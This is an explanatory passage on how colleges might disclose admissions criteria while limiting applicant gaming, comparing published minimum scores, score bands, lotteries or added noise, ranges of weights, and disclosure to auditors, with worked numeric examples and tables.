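Some arguments for disclosure don't depend on its effect on accuracy. An applicant cannot challenge a mistake if she doesn't know the criteria, and outsiders who see only the results cannot tell carelessness from a hard choice. Cofone and Strandburg extend this argument to private institutions in fields such as education, credit and housing, where the law already imposes duties to the public, including not to discriminate. American fair-credit laws require lenders to give rejected loan applicants some explanation.

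An explanation after the decision helps college applicants less than it helps borrowers, because applicants have already spent years choosing courses and preparing for tests, and they normally apply to college only once. If colleges owe applicants the criteria at all, they should disclose them early.

On this view, disclosure can be worthwhile even if it leads to some gaming. Cofone and Strandburg say they would accept some gaming by a disadvantaged group if the rule makes more mistakes about that group and disclosure also creates pressure to reduce the disparity.

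The reply is that other applicants are also owed an accurate decision, because when places are limited, each one won by gaming is taken from someone else. Cofone and Strandburg accept part of this. They acknowledge that a richer group may be better able to exploit a published rule, and that a secret, gameable rule is sometimes the best available because a better one would be too difficult or expensive to design. In such cases they would publish the parts that nobody can game and show the rest to an overseer.

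The two claims conflict less if applicants are owed only the information they need to act. Ben needs to know whether to work on his test score or his grades, and whether he has any chance. The difference between a weight of 0.60 and one of 0.63 would rarely change either answer. This is a reason to tell him much more than a list of factors, but it doesn't require disclosing the whole formula.

### A published minimum

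The Yale committee's proposed minimum score would save applicants who fall below it the fee and time of applying, but those above it would learn only that the college will consider them.

How hard applicants work to reach a minimum score depends on their chance of admission once they reach it. Reaching the minimum is worth the value of a place multiplied by that chance. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a place is worth $10,000 and each test point costs advantaged applicants $500 and disadvantaged applicants $1,000.

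| Chance of a place for an applicant who just reaches the minimum | Value of reaching it | Most points an advantaged applicant will buy | Most points a disadvantaged applicant will buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | $1,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 4% | $400 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

A minimum at a very selective college should therefore cause much less gaming than the same minimum at a college that admits everyone who meets it. But the amount of gaming also depends on the dollar values. If a place were worth $100,000, an advantaged applicant with a 4 percent chance of admission would buy up to 8 points and a disadvantaged one up to 4.

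The extra effort comes from applicants just below the minimum. Those far below it give up, and those above it gain nothing more from it, although application readers may still reward a higher score. A minimum also rewards retaking the test. Fay, whose true score is 1200, is more than three times as likely to reach a minimum of 1250 in four attempts as in one.

A minimum score mainly hurts strong applicants from schools where a slightly lower score is impressive. A college that reads scores in context might want to admit Lena with a 1400, but a minimum of 1450 for everyone would exclude her. The college could set the minimum low enough to avoid this, but then few of the applicants with no real chance would learn that they have none. It could also set different minimums for different schools, but that rule would be harder to explain.

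Applicants may also treat a minimum as a target, much as the flat Irish bonus encouraged students to aim for a bare pass. A college can reduce this risk by publishing the typical scores of admitted students next to the minimum.

A minimum score provides some accountability if it has no exceptions, because an outsider with the records could check whether the college admitted any athletes or alumni children below it. It does not show how the college chose among the applicants above it.

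### Score bands

If a testing agency reports only which band a student's score falls in, such as the top third, one more point matters only to students near the edge of a band. In *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2026) ask when such bands can leave every student at least as well off as exact rankings do. They consider a country where one central test decides who goes to which college.

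Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in an earlier paper with the same title, describe how less information worsens the match between students and colleges but also leads students to compete less hard.

To see how everyone can gain, suppose 300 students compete for three colleges with 100 places each. Every student values the middle college $10,000 more than the least popular one, and the top college $10,000 more than the middle one. With exact rankings, competition raises the score needed for the middle college until the 200th-ranked student has to put in $10,000 of effort, as much as she gains by getting in. The 100th-ranked student could reach that score with $6,000 of effort, and the strongest student with $4,000.

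The 100th-ranked student could therefore be $4,000 better off at the middle college, so she will spend up to $16,000 on a place at the top one. The score needed for the top college rises until reaching it costs her that much. The strongest student spends about $10,700 to reach the same score.

Now suppose the agency reports exact scores for the top 100 and puts everyone else in one band. The two lower colleges fill their places at random from the band. Without any effort, each student in the band has an even chance of getting into the middle college, and that chance is worth $5,000. The 100th-ranked student now has a better alternative to the top college, so she will spend only $15,000 to get in, and the score needed for admission there falls for everyone.

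| Student's rank | Gain after effort with exact rankings | Gain after effort with one band for the lowest 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | $9,300 | $10,000 |
| 100th | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| 200th | $0 | $5,000 |
| 300th | $0 | $5,000 |

The result depends on how much students waste on competing. If the 100th-ranked student could have reached the middle college for only $2,000, she would have kept $8,000 under exact rankings, and the band would make her worse off. *Reducing the costs of preparing for high stakes exams by reporting scores coarsely* (2022), a blog post about the research, makes the same point about the highest scorers, who can gain from bands if preparation is costly enough. Krishna and colleagues also apply their model to Turkish admissions data and, as in this example, consider a band for the lowest performers.

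Only the students gain, not the colleges. In the example, the middle college used to get students ranked 101 to 200 and now gets a random half of those ranked 101 to 300. The calculation also treats effort purely as a loss. If students learn useful algebra while they compete, a band that lets 200 of them stop studying also reduces what they learn, which the table leaves out.

Bands would be harder to introduce in the United States, where colleges also use grades, essays and activities, because students in the same band would have more reason to compete on those. A single college could promise to ignore differences within a band, but it would still see the exact scores and be tempted to use them. If the bands were 100 points wide, a student with 1290 would also have a real reason to retake the test to reach 1300. Students already do this without such a reason.

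### Lotteries and added noise

A lottery or deliberate noise lets a college publish its whole rule and still weaken the incentive to chase the last few points. In Liu and colleagues' lotteries, the college draws at random from a group of top-ranked applicants. Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the scores.

Suppose a college publishes a cutoff but adds a random number to each applicant's score before applying it. If the random numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, an applicant exactly at the cutoff has an even chance, and one more point raises that chance by about 8 percentage points. If a place is worth $10,000, the first extra point is worth about $800. An advantaged applicant, who pays $500 a point, buys about 5 points and raises her chance to 83 percent. A disadvantaged applicant, who pays $1,000 a point, buys none and stays at 50 percent.

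If the standard deviation is 10 points instead, an extra point is never worth more than about $400, so neither applicant buys any. A little noise can therefore leave the advantage of money in place, while more noise removes it. But more noise also causes more admissions mistakes. An applicant 10 points below the cutoff now gets in 16 percent of the time, and one 10 points above it is rejected just as often. Whether the college admits a better class depends on how many mistakes gaming caused before.

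Because SAT scores depend partly on luck, students can gain by retaking the test. If the college adds its own noise only once, after applications close, applicants can't try again for a better result.

Noise, like Liu and colleagues' lotteries, works only if applicants trust it, so the college should let someone check the draw. Secrecy can undermine even a lottery. Cofone and Strandburg report that New York City officials defended withholding details of the school lottery from families partly by arguing that parents would game the system. A parent who knows a child's lottery number may list different schools, but she cannot improve the number.

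### Ranges and partial descriptions

A college can also describe its rule truthfully but vaguely. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, model a decision-maker who announces a set of possible rules and privately chooses one. A regulator limits how vague the announcement may be. People in the model are so cautious that they make an effort only if it will succeed under every rule in the set.

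The first option is a vague cutoff. As in an earlier example, suppose untutored scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, applicants with 60 or more are qualified, and anyone will buy enough tutoring to gain up to 20 points if it guarantees a place.

| What the college announces | Cutoff it uses | Applicants it judges wrongly | Average tutoring that qualified applicants buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cutoff is 60 | 60 | 20% | 0 points |
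| The cutoff is 80 | 80 | 0% | 5 points |
| The cutoff is between 60 and 80 | 60 | 0% | 5 points |

In the last row, an applicant who starts at 50 can't be sure of reaching the cutoff, so she buys no tutoring and the college rejects her. Qualified applicants who start below 80 buy enough tutoring to be safe, although they would have got in without it. The vague announcement fixes the mistakes of a cutoff that ignores tutoring, but it does no better than truthfully announcing a cutoff of 80 and costs applicants just as much. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that a vague cutoff can never beat the best exact one.

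Publishing only a range for the weights can do more. Suppose the cutoff on the index is 75 and an applicant has 60 on both test and grades. If she knows that w is 0.8, she can get in with about 19 more test points and no more grade points. If she knows only that w is between 0.4 and 0.8, those test points might not be enough. She could be sure of getting in by raising both scores by 15 points. The range makes it harder to get in by raising one score, which helps the college if the test is easy to game and grades are not. It can also lead applicants to waste effort. An applicant with 85 on the test and 60 in grades has an index of 80 at the true weight of 0.8, but only 70 at a weight of 0.4, so she may work on her grades when she doesn't need to.

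Hikri and Rosenfeld simulated the effect on data they designed to illustrate it. A rule that ignored gaming judged 62.9 percent of people correctly, and the best fully published rule reached 88.4 percent. Announcing two possible rules raised this to 94.5 percent, and three raised it to 99.2 percent. In another simulation, the burden on qualified people first fell as the number of possible rules grew, then rose moderately.

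Their second set of simulations used real records from Alabama to predict who had a job. When the researchers chose the weights and the ranges together, accuracy rose as they allowed wider ranges, then levelled off. When they took a rule designed for full publication and added ranges around it afterwards, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, no better than a coin toss. This is probably because such a rule sets a high bar on the assumption that qualified people will work to reach it, and many of them stop trying once the rule is vague. A college that published loose ranges around its existing formula could make the same mistake.

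These results depend heavily on the assumption that people are cautious. In the cutoff example, an applicant who starts at 50 might gamble on enough tutoring to gain 10 points, and she would get in. In the model, people don't respond at all when the formula is completely secret, but participants in Kenya changed their phone use even when they couldn't see the formula.

Publishing a range helps poorer applicants only as long as nobody can buy a better estimate of the weight. Applicants who hear "between 0.4 and 0.8" may act on the midpoint, 0.6. If Cara and Hana both do this, Cara's lead is 4.8 points instead of 6.4, as in the earlier example of partial disclosure. But if Cara's adviser has worked out the true weight and Hana still acts on 0.6, the lead grows to 7.6.

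Hikri and Rosenfeld contrast their work with *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), in which Cohen and colleagues study how a decision-maker can benefit by controlling what people know about a rule it has already chosen. People in that model share the decision-maker's prior beliefs and respond to what is likely rather than to the worst case. A college would need evidence about which model better describes real applicants before it could tell whether disclosing a given range would help.

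### Full disclosure to auditors

The last design separates the people who check the rule from the people who might game it. Cofone and Strandburg regard disclosure to the public as the ideal, but recommend a narrower audience when publication would meaningfully increase gaming and somebody still needs to examine the rule. They suggest three:

- Independent auditors, who examine the rule and publish their conclusions without the details.
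- An expert government agency, which receives regular reports.
- A court, which can limit access to the parties' lawyers and experts or have the judge read the material in private.

They also favour disclosure in stages. An institution would first publish its error rates and its outcomes by group, which they consider safe from gaming, and would have to reveal more if those figures raised suspicion.

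Applicants may learn from an audit that the college follows its own rule, or that it rejects too many good students from little-known schools, but not whether to spend the summer studying for the SAT. They therefore prepare roughly as they did under secrecy, making the same wrong guesses, and those with good advisers keep their advantage. An audit helps applicants only later, if it leads the college to correct its mistakes.

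Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that auditors have interests of their own. A firm that the college pays may be reluctant to criticise it. They think agency review makes most sense for private institutions, but an agency can also have political aims. In the current American dispute, the government that wants to inspect admissions records is also trying to change who gets in. Cofone and Strandburg suggest paying attention to who funds auditors, and perhaps giving other representatives a legal duty of loyalty to the people they represent.

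Holistic review has no formula to disclose. An auditor would have to estimate the weights from thousands of files and would still not know why a reader liked a particular essay.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Gaming | Accuracy | Burden on applicants | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published minimum | Rises just below the line | Falls if the line ignores an applicant's school | Falls for those with no chance, rises just below the line | Outsiders with the records can spot exceptions |
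| Score bands | Falls within bands, rises at their edges | Falls, because colleges see less | Falls, sometimes for everyone | Depends on colleges not using exact scores |
| Lottery or added noise | Falls if the element of chance is large enough | Falls, unless gaming was causing more mistakes | Falls for those near the cutoff | High if someone can check the draw |
| Range of weights | Falls if applicants are cautious | Can rise or fall | Includes some wasted effort | Low without an audit |
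| Disclosure to auditors only | Hardly changes | Rises if the audit leads to corrections | Hardly changes | High towards auditors, low towards applicants |

A college can combine these designs, and several of them work better with an auditor. Applicants can't check whether the true weight lies inside the published range, whether the college ignored differences within a band, or whether the draw was random. An auditor with the files could confirm all three without revealing the exact weight. The college could also publish that weight after the admissions round. This would let rejected applicants check their own results, but next year's applicants would know the weight unless the college changed it.
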